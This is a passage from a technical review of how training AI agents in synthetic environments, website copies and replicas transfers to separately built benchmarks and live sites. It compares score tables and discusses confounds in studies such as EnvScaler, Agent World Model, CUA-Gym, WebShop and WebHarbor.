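The shop benchmark, E-Commerce Bench, is also less independent of the training than the other two. Eight of the nine people who developed VHD-Play also worked on it. Both involve restocking while demand is hidden. In VHD-Play's negotiation family, the agent negotiates about 25 deals with a program, carries its money from one deal to the next and goes bankrupt at zero. The shop's suppliers also follow programmed bargaining rules, and the agent can go bankrupt there too. The benchmark has different tools and data, so the agent couldn't have memorized the answers, but it had practised restocking and bargaining, two of the main skills involved.

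To test whether other environments would work equally well, Shen and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of steps on 2,200 tasks from EnvScaler. That version scored 58.56 on the function-calling tasks, below the untrained model. It reached 0.753 on travel plans and finished all five shop years, but its average balance was only ¥52,661. The comparison favours VHD-Play, but it doesn't show that solving the problem first caused the difference. VHD-Play's tasks also required longer planning and resembled the shop more closely, and the researchers didn't test the reward separately from the rest of the design.

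The agent did not operate a live application in any of these tests. The closest were BFCL's web-search tasks, which can use a real search service, and the agent's score on them rose by two points.

### Coding problems as tool environments

Another way to know the answer in advance is to start with a program that computes it. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns programming exercises into environments where the agent must work through the steps with tools instead of writing code.

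One exercise is to find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. In the CodeGym version, the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8, but the agent sees only the target and the length of the list. It calls a tool to look up one position at a time, finds 9 and 5, and submits 9. The reward is 1 if the submitted number matches the output of the original solution and 0 otherwise. Unlike VHD-Play's reward, it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

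A language model writes the tools, so they may not be sufficient for the task. The researchers therefore prompt a model for ten programs that solve the task using only those tools, and they keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. They also remove tasks that need fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, and those that a 32-billion-parameter model solves more than once in four attempts. This leaves about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks. Training a model on the filtered set instead of the unfiltered one raised its average score on six outside benchmarks from 46.2 to 49.6.

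A model that reasons well can still solve some tasks without most of the tools. In one, the agent has to find the largest rectangle in a bar chart, and the first tool gives it the height of every bar, which is all it needs to work out the answer. QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, often took such shortcuts. It still used far fewer tool calls than the reference solutions when Du and colleagues gave it longer lists and larger numbers. Its answers were correct and deserved the reward, but it got less practice at acting step by step, which is where Shen and colleagues' untrained model failed.

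The outside benchmarks included the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld, neither of which involves writing code:

| Model | τ-bench, retail | ALFWorld | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 → 7.6 | 43.6 → 51.3 | 24.2 → 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.0 → 39.2 | 59.2 → 72.8 | 35.9 → 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.4 → 54.4 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 42.3 → 49.6 |
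| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2 → 57.0 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 46.2 → 50.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.7 → 43.0 | 62.4 → 64.4 | 54.2 → 56.6 |

Each of the five models improved on average, which is more convincing than an improvement in a single model. The tasks also differ from the training environments much more than a simulated shop differs from a simulated warehouse. Du and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but the 72-billion-parameter model, which trained for half as many steps, gained less than the 32-billion and 14-billion ones. QwQ-32B's score on logic puzzles fell by 3.3 points.

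Because CodeGym has known solutions, the researchers could compare reinforcement learning with imitation. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 10,000 attempts by the reference programs. Its score on new CodeGym tasks rose from 30.1 to 65.6, but its average on outside benchmarks fell from 42.3 to 41.3. The programs' tool calls come with no reasoning for the model to imitate, which may be why the skill didn't transfer. Imitating a stronger language model's successful attempts raised the outside average to 47.9. Reinforcement learning did slightly better, at 49.6, but on τ-bench's airline tasks it scored 31.2, against 44.8 for imitating the stronger model.

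## Transfer to benchmarks built separately from the training environments

The simulated shop in the previous section shares developers and skills with the environments its agents trained in. A benchmark built by other people is a more independent test because its software, tasks and checks have a different origin. An agent that has learned only the quirks of one generator will not score higher on it. Researchers use such a benchmark as a substitute for the real application when they measure a transfer gain.

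The benchmarks that stand in for real applications are usually resettable simulations too. In τ-bench, for example, a simulated customer asks to change a booking, and a program checks a small database afterwards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EnvScaler's environments lack the delays, network problems and error patterns of real systems, and τ-bench mostly lacks them too. When training and test leave out the same difficulty, the score can't show whether the agent would cope with it. These benchmarks therefore test whether skills carry over to unfamiliar tools and rules, but provide much less evidence about how an agent would perform on live services.

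### Results for tool use

Four of the systems described earlier have results for versions of the same open model, Alibaba's Qwen3. AgentScaler uses only supervised fine-tuning, and Agent World Model uses only reinforcement learning, in 526 of its 1,000 environments. The other two use both. EnvScaler takes demonstrations from 140 environments and uses the remaining 51 for reinforcement learning, while EnvFactory uses 1,622 demonstrations and then 953 conversations for reinforcement learning.

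The table gives scores before and after training. The first column of results covers the multi-turn tasks in version 3 of BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard. The second covers customer service tasks. EnvScaler was tested on τ-bench, and the others on its successor, τ²-bench. AgentScaler's scores in the second column are simple averages of the three τ²-bench domains.

| System | Model size | BFCL, multi-turn | Customer service | Another benchmark |
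|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | 4B | – | 45.6 → 55.5 | ACEBench: 49.5 → 65.9 |
| | 8B | – | 31.7 → 49.4 | ACEBench: 65.9 → 67.4 |
| | 30B | – | 47.7 → 61.8 | ACEBench: 67.2 → 75.7 |
| EnvScaler | 1.7B | 9.8 → 23.0 | 12.5 → 16.3 | ACEBench, agent tasks: 32.0 → 50.0 |
| | 4B | 25.4 → 38.0 | 33.4 → 41.1 | ACEBench, agent tasks: 55.3 → 70.6 |
| | 8B | 28.9 → 41.9 | 38.2 → 44.8 | ACEBench, agent tasks: 60.0 → 72.5 |
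| Agent World Model | 4B | 39.4 → 38.0 | 15.8 → 22.6 | MCP-Universe: 6.2 → 6.7 |
| | 8B | 43.9 → 45.0 | 26.4 → 33.5 | MCP-Universe: 6.7 → 11.2 |
| | 14B | 47.0 → 51.9 | 36.7 → 39.0 | MCP-Universe: 8.4 → 12.3 |
| EnvFactory | 1.7B | 16.8 → 28.4 | 14.6 → 15.1 | MCP-Atlas: 1.0 → 3.1 |
| | 4B | 33.5 → 48.5 | 25.3 → 30.1 | MCP-Atlas: 4.1 → 10.0 |
| | 8B | 41.3 → 49.0 | 32.3 → 33.7 | MCP-Atlas: 5.2 → 13.8 |

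Only one of these 33 comparisons shows a decline. The gains range from less than a point to 18 points, and no system leads on every benchmark. Yuan and colleagues achieved a larger gain of nearly 36 points on τ²-bench, as described earlier. However, their training also used environments built by other people, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the synthetic ones.

Some of the benchmarks are less separate from the training than they look. Fang and colleagues had closely reproduced some of τ-bench's domains, so AgentScaler may have trained on something very like the test. But familiarity with those domains can't explain why the 8-billion-parameter model improved most in telecom, a domain that τ²-bench added. Its score there rose from 23.5 to 45.4, compared with 41.2 to 58.8 in retail and 30.5 to 44.0 in airlines.

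Song and colleagues tested whether training environments need to resemble the benchmark. They ranked EnvScaler's environments by how closely the descriptions of their topics and tools matched those in BFCL, then trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. The two copies scored almost the same, and both did much better than the untrained model, so practice with the same subject matter evidently wasn't the main source of the gain. However, both halves came from the same generator and teacher model, so the agent could have learned their shared style of tool call or way of working.

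### How much comes from the teacher

EnvScaler trains models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on demonstrations that a 30-billion-parameter model produces in synthetic environments. Part of their improvement therefore comes from imitating a stronger model. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, demonstrations account for 8.1 points of the 8-billion-parameter model's 13-point gain.

Training without demonstrations shows more clearly what the environments contribute. When Song and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly, the same model's score on those tasks rose from 28.9 to 37.6, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained only 2.4 points, probably because it seldom succeeded on its own. Xu and colleagues' results with EnvFactory were similar but less consistent. Direct reinforcement learning raised their 4-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL from 33.5 to 41.4 but lowered the 8-billion-parameter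 model's score on τ²-bench from 32.3 to 29.1. Agent World Model's gains all come from reinforcement learning, although a strong model, GPT-5, judged the attempts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the judge's contribution by training otherwise similar agents with three kinds of reward: the checking code alone, a model judge alone, and the usual combination, in which the judge sees the code's report. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the overall BFCL score was 60.0 for code alone, 55.5 for the judge alone and 65.9 for both. On MCP-Universe, the agent trained with code alone scored 5.6, below the untrained model's 6.7. Xu and colleagues found that a reward based only on the final state led to lower BFCL scores than one that gave equal weight to the final state and the sequence of calls. Both results suggest that a state check works better alongside a second source of evidence.

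### One agent, two test set-ups

Agent World Model and EnvScaler both released their trained models, and other teams have tested them. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested EnvScaler's models alongside their own, and Xu and colleagues later tested both. The results for the 8-billion-parameter versions disagree badly. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in points:

| Trained agent and benchmark | Tested by Agent World Model's developers | Tested by EnvFactory's developers |
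|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, BFCL single-turn | +20.9 | +0.5 |
| EnvScaler, BFCL single-turn | −25.9 | +0.4 |
| Agent World Model, BFCL multi-turn | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| EnvScaler, BFCL multi-turn | +1.1 | +10.6 |
| Agent World Model, τ²-bench | +7.0 | −3.9 |
| EnvScaler, τ²-bench | +13.0 | +2.0 |

(The first team reports single-turn tasks in several groups, and the table uses the "non-live" group. The groups don't match exactly, but a difference of this size needs another explanation.)

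The most likely explanation is the way the agent calls its tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues adapted each benchmark so that an agent sees just two functions, one that lists the available tools and one that calls them. The untrained model completed about 60% of the single-turn tasks in that set-up, compared with 84% in the other team's. The model could evidently make simple function calls already, so much of Agent World Model's 21-point gain probably comes from learning to make them through an unfamiliar interface. EnvScaler's agent, which had trained with ordinary function calls, scored 34% through that interface. It also scored 90% on tasks where the right answer is to call nothing, as one would expect from an agent that often failed to make a call.

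The gain on separate benchmarks also depended on how much of the interaction history the agent could see. Agent World Model trains its agents with only the last three rounds of interaction in view. When Wang, Xu and colleagues gave the trained 4-billion-parameter agent its full history, its τ²-bench score fell from 22.6 to 9.4, well below the untrained model's 15.8. They also trained a version on the same environments and tasks with the full history from the start. Tested with the full history, it barely improved on the untrained model, scoring 55.4 against 54.9 on BFCL, 15.9 against 15.8 on τ²-bench, and 6.2 on MCP-Universe both before and after training.

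A transfer gain therefore depends on both the agent and its test set-up. Comparisons within each study are still informative because the model is tested with the same set-up before and after training, but rankings of systems across studies are of little use. A developer who plans to deploy an agent with a certain tool interface and memory limit would do well to train and test it with that interface and limit.

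These retests also suggest that sounder environments don't always make better agents. Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 inspect 100 environments from each system, and it classified 14% of the tasks in Agent World Model and 57% in EnvScaler as blocked by faults. (With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 11.5% and 47%.) Yet EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent did better on τ²-bench in both teams' tests. The demonstrations used to train it may explain this, because a teacher's sensible steps are worth imitating even if a fault prevents the last one, a protection that an agent learning from rewards alone doesn't have.

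### What the agents had not practised

Some scores fell in ways the averages don't show, and several of these drops match gaps in the training. Agent World Model has no tasks that an agent should refuse, and its reward penalises replies that don't follow the tool-call format. Its 8-billion-parameter agent fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the BFCL tasks that test whether an agent tries to use an irrelevant function. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the format reward. The drop was small or absent at the other two model sizes.

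AgentScaler had similar results in ACEBench's "Special" category, which includes requests with missing or faulty information. The 4-billion-parameter model's score in this category fell from 84.7 to 76.7, and from 85.3 to 70.0 on the Chinese version, while its overall scores rose by 16 and 22 points. The 30-billion-parameter model also lost a few points in this category, but the 8-billion-parameter model improved. Training only on tasks that can be completed seems to make some models too ready to act.

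Song and colleagues traced one such gap to the training demonstrations. Some BFCL tasks withhold a necessary function, and others withhold a parameter that the agent has to ask for. EnvScaler's demonstrations include conversations in which the user reveals information gradually, but none in which a tool is missing. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 22.0 to 29.5 on the tasks with missing parameters and stayed level on those with missing functions, at 33.0 against 33.5. Fine-tuning only on tasks with complete instructions raised the missing-parameter score only to 23.5.

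EnvFactory's agents also got worse at τ²-bench's telecom tasks at all three model sizes, and this loss is harder to explain. The drop was clearest in the largest model, whose score fell from 21.9 to 13.2. These tasks often require the agent to guide a customer through changes on the customer's own phone, but the agents had practised something similar, since EnvFactory's simulated users carry out instructions. The drop appeared after training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of it.

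Training also helps less on longer tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted BFCL tasks by the number of tool calls they require. Their 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 points on the simplest group, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. The first two figures probably overstate what the agent learned about the tasks themselves, because the unfamiliar interface hurt performance most on simple calls. On τ²-bench, the gain shrinks less, from 9.3 points to 4.5. Fang and colleagues also found that AgentScaler's accuracy on τ-bench falls as the number of tool calls grows, as it does for other models.

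### Tests with real tool servers

Two of the benchmarks, MCP-Universe and MCP-Atlas, connect agents to real tool servers instead of simulated ones. Tool servers are programs that let models use outside services. The tasks include looking up locations, analysing financial data and controlling a browser. Because the data can change and a service can respond slowly or fail, these tests come closest to the conditions that synthetic environments leave out.

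Agent World Model's gains on MCP-Universe are small in absolute terms. The published percentages imply a test of 179 tasks, of which the 8-billion-parameter model completed 12 before training and about 20 after. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 15 to 22, and the 4-billion-parameter model from 11 to 12. Most of the extra successes were in finance and location tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues left out tasks that needed a GitHub or Notion account, which removed a common complication of using live software.

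EnvFactory did better on MCP-Atlas. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 291 tasks, which would mean its 8-billion-parameter model went from 15 successes to 40. Training on demonstrations alone raised the count to 24, so reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain. In the same test, EnvScaler's agent completed 28 tasks and Agent World Model's completed 18. All three systems produced some gain on real servers, which is better evidence of usefulness than a further ten-point gain on simulated airline customer service. Even so, the best of these agents failed 86% of the tasks.

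It is unclear from the scores how much the servers' unreliability contributed to those failures. An agent can fail because a service timed out or because it chose the wrong tool, and it could choose the wrong tool just as easily in a simulation. None of the four teams trained a matching agent on real servers, so the effect of training on simulated servers instead of real ones is also unknown.

### Computer use

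Agents that work through a screen have a different set of benchmarks. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5 on 10,858 CUA-Gym tasks and tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a collection of desktop tasks, and on WebArena's imitation websites:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35B, before training | 54.5 | 40.8 |
| The same model after training | 62.1 | 44.5 |
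| Qwen3.5, 397B, before training | 62.2 | 54.0 |
| The same model after training | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 65.6 |

CUA-Gym's two trained models gain 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld but only 3.7 and 2.0 on WebArena. On OSWorld, the larger model nearly matches Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplied CUA-Gym's demonstrations, but on WebArena it trails by almost ten points.

Reinforcement learning produced the OSWorld gain. The smaller model scored about 53 after imitating successful demonstrations, slightly below its starting score, and improved only once it learned from its own attempts. These are single training runs, as Wang, Lu and colleagues point out, so a difference as small as two points could easily change in a second run.

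OSWorld is also much closer to the training than WebArena is. CUA-Gym's desktop programs include LibreOffice's spreadsheet and the code editor VS Code, which OSWorld also uses. The smaller model's largest gains were on OSWorld's spreadsheet, VS Code and multi-application tasks. CUA-Gym also stores its tasks in OSWorld's format and runs them on OSWorld's virtual machines, so the agent faced new tasks in a familiar setting. That is a fair test of whether an agent learns something useful from generated tasks and state checks, but the gain is little evidence of whether practice in a mock app prepares an agent for software that someone else wrote.

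WebArena is the better test of that, since none of its sites is among the 94 mock apps. The separation isn't complete, because WebArena has a GitLab site and a Reddit-style forum, and CUA-Gym includes imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Still, WebArena's code and pages were different from the ones in CUA-Gym.

The agents may have gained less on WebArena because they had little practice on the web, so the smaller gains don't establish that mock apps transfer badly. About 86% of the tasks in the full CUA-Gym dataset use only desktop programs, another 6% combine the desktop with a mock app, and only 7% take place entirely in mock apps. If the training sample had the same mix, it contained about 800 tasks set entirely in mock apps, spread over dozens of apps. Training one agent only on the mock apps and another only on the desktop programs, then testing both on WebArena, would separate the effect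 of limited practice from that of poor transfer.

### Variety or volume

Developers with a fixed budget can build more environments, write more tasks for those they have, or collect more attempts at each task. Wang, Lu and colleagues claim that widening the pool from 10 environments to 80 brings gains that a larger number of rollouts can't replace. They fine-tuned three copies of the smaller model on successful demonstrations in CUA-Gym's mock apps and tested them on OSWorld-Verified:

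| | 3,000 rollouts | 6,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| **10 environments** | Starting point | Not tested |
| **80 environments** | Modest improvement | Substantially larger further improvement |

The first comparison, which held the number of rollouts at 3,000, is sound. Spreading them over 80 environments instead of 10 helped somewhat. Doubling the rollouts in the 80 environments then helped more. On its face, this is evidence that the number of rollouts matters.

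The experiment didn't test whether extra rollouts can replace extra environments, because it had no agent trained on 6,000 rollouts from 10 environments. If they can't, that agent would have to score lower than the one trained on 3,000 rollouts from 80 environments. But increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 raised the score less than doubling the rollouts did. If doubling helped as much with 10 environments as with 80, the untested agent would score higher, and the claim would be false. The claim could still be true if extra rollouts in 10 environments soon became repetitive, which is plausible. The researchers observe that the best agent had fewer rollouts *per environment* than the agent trained on 3,000 rollouts from 10 environments, but this doesn't settle the question, since the best agent had twice as many rollouts in total.

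Other studies have also varied the number of environments, but their results are hard to interpret for a related reason. Song and colleagues compared subsets of EnvScaler's demonstrations that covered different numbers of environments, and found that performance improved fastest between 0 and 20 environments. The subsets with more environments also had more demonstrations, so the curve combines the effects of both. Xu and colleagues trained on 50, 75 and 85 of EnvFactory's environments and saw diminishing returns, with the step from 50 to 75 helping more than the step from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second step should add less even if every environment were equally useful.

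In Agent World Model, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. It performed much worse than before training when trained on 10, but improved greatly with 100 and somewhat more with 526. They attribute the decline to overfitting on the smallest pool. With ten tasks each, ten environments provide at most 100 tasks. A full-length run draws about 6,100 tasks, so it would repeat each one about 60 times, compared with about twice for each of the 3,315 tasks in the largest pool. The decline could therefore come from having too few environments or too few tasks. Training on 10 environments with 3,000 tasks would help to distinguish between these explanations.

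CUA-Gym tests the effect of adding more tasks, but not more environments. Wang, Lu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks from the same starting model. OSWorld scores were highest with the largest set and showed no sign of levelling off. Because the tasks have different starting data, a larger set is also more varied. A new inbox in an old mail app may give an agent much of the novelty of a new app and take far less work to build.

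A developer with only a handful of environments has good reason to build more, or at least to write many more tasks, before a long course of reinforcement learning. For a developer who already has 80, the CUA-Gym result suggests that collecting more successful rollouts is more useful than adding apps just to increase their number. This comes from one supervised fine-tuning experiment, in which the training apps ran in a browser and the test was mostly on the desktop. New apps might be worth more to an agent that will work on unfamiliar websites.

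## Training on copies of applications and testing on the originals

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section are resettable simulations, like the environments the agents were trained in. A more direct test of transfer is to train an agent on a copy of an application and test it on the original. Researchers have tried this with online shops, WeChat mini-apps and ordinary websites. However, some of the "originals" are self-hosted test sites, and some agents were trained on copies of one set of sites and tested on a different set.

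### From a mock shop to Amazon and eBay

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, reported an early test of this kind. They filled a mock shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon, and crowdworkers wrote 12,087 shopping requests for it. One request is for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. The agent searches, opens products, picks options such as size and colour, and clicks "Buy". A program then scores the purchase:

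r = t × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

A and O are the numbers of attributes and options in the request, and a and o are how many of them the purchase matches. The value of p is 1 if the price is within the limit, and t lowers the score if the agent bought the wrong kind of product. The attributes are part of the hidden state. An attempt succeeds only if r is 1.

The researchers trained one agent to imitate about 1,000 human demonstrations and improved a copy of it with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they used the simple rule of typing the whole request into the search box and buying the first result. They then tried 100 requests on the live Amazon and eBay sites, without further training, and scored the purchases by hand.

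| | Mock shop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |

Performance dropped by only two to four points on Amazon and about eight on eBay. However, the simple rule did twice as well on Amazon as in the mock shop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. The imitating agent's lead over the rule therefore shrank from almost 20 points in the mock shop to 8 on Amazon, and a lead of 8 points could be due to chance in a sample of 100 requests. Its 14-point lead on eBay is less likely to be due to chance. People succeeded on 65% of the requests on Amazon and 40% on eBay.

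A script extracted the title, price and options from each Amazon page and rebuilt the page in the mock shop's plain text format. Unlike human shoppers, the agents therefore never had to navigate Amazon's layout. Only searches and product views reached the live site, while the test program handled option selections and the purchase locally. The experiment tested whether the agents' ways of searching and choosing would work with a different search engine and catalogue.

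Those habits carried over to Amazon, including a bad one. In the mock shop, reinforcement learning made the agent buy sooner, shortening its average attempt from 9.4 steps to 4.8. Its score for choosing the right options also fell, from 45.2 to 38.9. On Amazon, the agent with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 on options, against 53.7 for the agent without it.

### A separate copy for every task

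The WeChat agents that Cao and colleagues trained worked from screenshots of live mini-apps, so nothing translated the pages for them. The researchers didn't try to copy whole apps. They built a small web app for each task, with only the pages and program logic that the task requires:

1. **Record.** An agent attempts the task in the live mini-app while a program saves each screenshot and action. Failed attempts are useful too, because they still show the app's colours, buttons and order of pages.
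2. **Specify.** A model turns the recording and the task into detailed instructions for a programmer. The copy must fit a phone screen, accept any typed text and offer at least three plausible wrong choices. In the copy for the Lvliang weather task, the list of cities also includes Taiyuan and Datong.
3. **Write.** A coding model lists the files it needs and then writes them one at a time, including the state check.
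4. **Test.** The model reviews and tests the copy, as described earlier.

The 1,118 copies cost $302 in total, or about 27 cents each. They respond more than ten times as fast as the live apps, but a complete attempt is only about twice as fast (6.1 minutes instead of 13.6) because the agent's computation takes time in both.

Copying one task at a time also removes some of the difficulty. Successful attempts in the copies averaged between five and six steps. Attempts in the live apps were sometimes longer because of pop-ups and loading screens, which the copies mostly lack.

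On the 149 test tasks, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Agent | In the copies (state check) | In the live mini-apps (people's verdict) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58 | 55 |
| Trained on live apps | 66 | 61 |
| Trained on copies | 73 | 63 |

After training on copies, the agent completed 15 more tasks in the copies and 8 more in the live apps, so about half of the improvement transferred. Its performance drop from the copies to the live apps grew from 2.0 points before training to 6.7 afterwards, so it evidently learned some things that work only in the copies. The agent trained on live apps lost less between the two settings, completing 8 more tasks in the copies and 6 more in the live apps.

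None of these differences is large for a test of 149 tasks. If the two sets of results were independent, the transfer gain of 5.4 points would have a standard error of about 5.7 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

The two-task lead over live training is far too small to show that copies are better, and it shrinks to one task when both agents learn from a model judge. But about one in six copies failed its own browser test and stayed in the set, which probably held back the agent that trained on them. The experiment suggests the copies were roughly as useful as the live apps and far cheaper, although a moderate advantage for either could have gone undetected.

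Cao and colleagues also trained agents on 240, 480 and 969 copies, and success rose with the number of copies. They conclude that the number of copies limits performance more than their fidelity does. But they measured this improvement only in other copies, where a lack of fidelity wouldn't be apparent. Repeating the test in the live apps would show whether training on more copies also improves success there.

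### Replicas that people have reviewed

For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues put more work into fewer copies. They first record people using a website. A coding agent turns the recordings into a specification and builds a replica with its own interface, server and database. The first version usually has buttons that do nothing and database records that change inconsistently. People try the replica and report problems, the agent fixes them, and after three to five rounds the replica behaves like the site in the recordings.

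The researchers also give the data a coherent story. The mock inbox belongs to an employee of a small IT firm, and its meeting invitations, project threads and regular correspondents fit together. A language model writes tasks by searching the database and browsing the finished site.

To test whether training in replicas helps on live sites, Awadallah and colleagues built four more replicas, of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to imitate GPT-5.4's successful rollouts in these replicas, along with a small number of rollouts on unrelated sites. A control model learned only from the unrelated rollouts, which were enough to make sure that it could operate the browser. Both models then attempted tasks on the four live sites. The tasks came from WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, and a model judge scored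 the attempts.

| Agent | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| Control data plus replica data | 92.5% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| Fara-1.5 (9B), full training | 96.7% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 89.8% |

The replica data raised success on all four sites. The percentages suggest a test of about 150 tasks, of which the agent would have completed 125 with the replica data and 110 without it. This 15-task gain is about twice its standard error, so it is stronger evidence than the eight-task gain in WeChat. The gain also appeared even though the real sites have advertisements, delays and layout differences that the replicas don't reproduce.

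The experiment can't show whether the agent learned specifics of the target sites, such as where GitHub keeps its filters, or became better at using websites in general, because the control model had neither the target sites nor the additional rollouts. A second control could have trained on the same number of rollouts from replicas of four other sites. If it had also reached 83%, familiarity with the target sites would have contributed little. Training a third model on rollouts from the four live sites would have shown how training on replicas compares with training on the originals.

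The released Fara-1.5 models provide little further evidence about replicas. Their training mix is 12.8% rollouts from synthetic environments and 60.0% rollouts on the web. The 9-billion-parameter model scores 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, compared with 34.1% for its predecessor, Fara-7B. Awadallah and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the synthetic environments, but they also changed the base model, the teacher and the checks on the training data, and they didn't train a version without the synthetic rollouts.

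The main six replicas, such as the inbox and the calendar, are meant for tasks that need a login or have irreversible effects. On new tasks in those replicas, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeds 71.8% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Fara-7B and 79.4% for GPT-5.4. There is no matching test in a live inbox. An agent can do a lot without logging in on the four sites in the transfer experiment, so the evidence for transfer comes from a different kind of task.

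### Cloning without a human reviewer

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system that leaves the whole process to a coding agent. VeriEnv gives GPT-5.2 screenshots of a website and prompts it to build a working clone with a database. The agent opens the clone in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, and reports and fixes any bugs it finds. Cloning a site and generating its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

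Each clone has a set of functions that read its data directly, and a model uses them to write tasks with known answers. One task is to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and monthly price of the first. A short program runs the same search through the functions, confirms that the task is possible and stores the answer for the check. Four graduate students who examined a sample of sites found that 90% of the features worked and 90% of the tasks were possible, but only 76% of the checks were correct. The most common fault was that resetting a site generated different data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Rerunning the program corrects this.

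In one experiment, Chae and colleagues cloned sites from WebArena, trained agents only on the clones and tested them on the WebArena sites. The agents' success rate rose over successive rounds of training, most clearly on the shop and the content-management site. They improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method in which the agent practises on the original site while models propose the tasks and score the attempts. The paper presents these results in a graph, without exact figures.

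The WebArena originals are websites that researchers run on their own machines, without the bot detection, changing stock or other users found on live sites. This experiment shows that an agent can learn a site from an independently written imitation of it, but it leaves out most of what makes live sites hard. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller on the web than in robotics if the clone faithfully reproduces the site's functions. That condition is hard to meet. Of 136 candidate sites, 39 failed to produce a usable environment, though some failed because more than 100 sites were running on a single server.

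They also tested transfer to live sites that they had not cloned for training. They trained two small models on 97 clones, using only the models' own rollouts that passed the checks. They then tested the models on 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, after removing tasks on sites that block agents. A model judge scored the attempts. Success rose from 13.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-4B (about 16 more tasks) and from 11.4% to 24.6% for Llama-3.2-3B (about 29 more tasks).

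In this case, the gains can't come from familiarity with the test sites, or from imitating a stronger agent, since each model learned from its own successes. But the models started with low scores, and at that level, learning to write actions in the correct format can make a difference. A third model, trained from Llama-3.2-3B on a large collection of existing web rollouts, did about as well, at 24.1%. The same collection lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 11.4%, however, so the clones were the more dependable source of training data.

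### Live training and copy training from the same starting point

The closest comparison between copies and live websites combines two projects. The first, *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites. The agent first imitated 412 successful rollouts from a much larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and network failures interrupted the attempts, so the researchers built a browser system that retries failed pages and records whether the site or the agent caused each failure.

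In the second, *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same starting model on copies instead, using the same algorithm, browser tools and GPT-4.1 reward. State checks ran during training only as a diagnostic, so any advantage of the copies must come from the sites and tasks rather than from access to the hidden state.

WebHarbor consists of 153 website copies that 57 volunteers built with coding agents over about five months. The builders use a list of tasks to decide which parts of a site to copy. On the Airbnb copy, for example, an agent has to log in, compare two saved cabins and book the first for two guests. Once the copy works, the builders add at least five near misses for each task, such as a product with the right features that costs too much. Reviewers then compare the copy with the live site and carry out every task, usually in two or three rounds of one to two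 hours each. In a pilot of 26 sites, reviewers found broken or shallow interactions in 14 and visual faults in 13, many of which the coding agents had overlooked.

The agent trained on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the copies. The researchers kept the copies of WebVoyager's 15 sites out of this training. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena subset (self-hosted) | New WebHarbor tasks (state check) |
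|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2 | 47.0 | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained on live sites | 74.1 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained on copies | 81.2 | 70.4 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

Reinforcement learning on WebHarbor's copies of websites raised the agent's scores on the two live benchmarks by 21.0 and 23.4 points. Training on live websites instead led to scores 7.1 and 3.4 points lower than training on the copies. The copies therefore seem to have prepared the agent for live websites at least as well as practice on live websites did.

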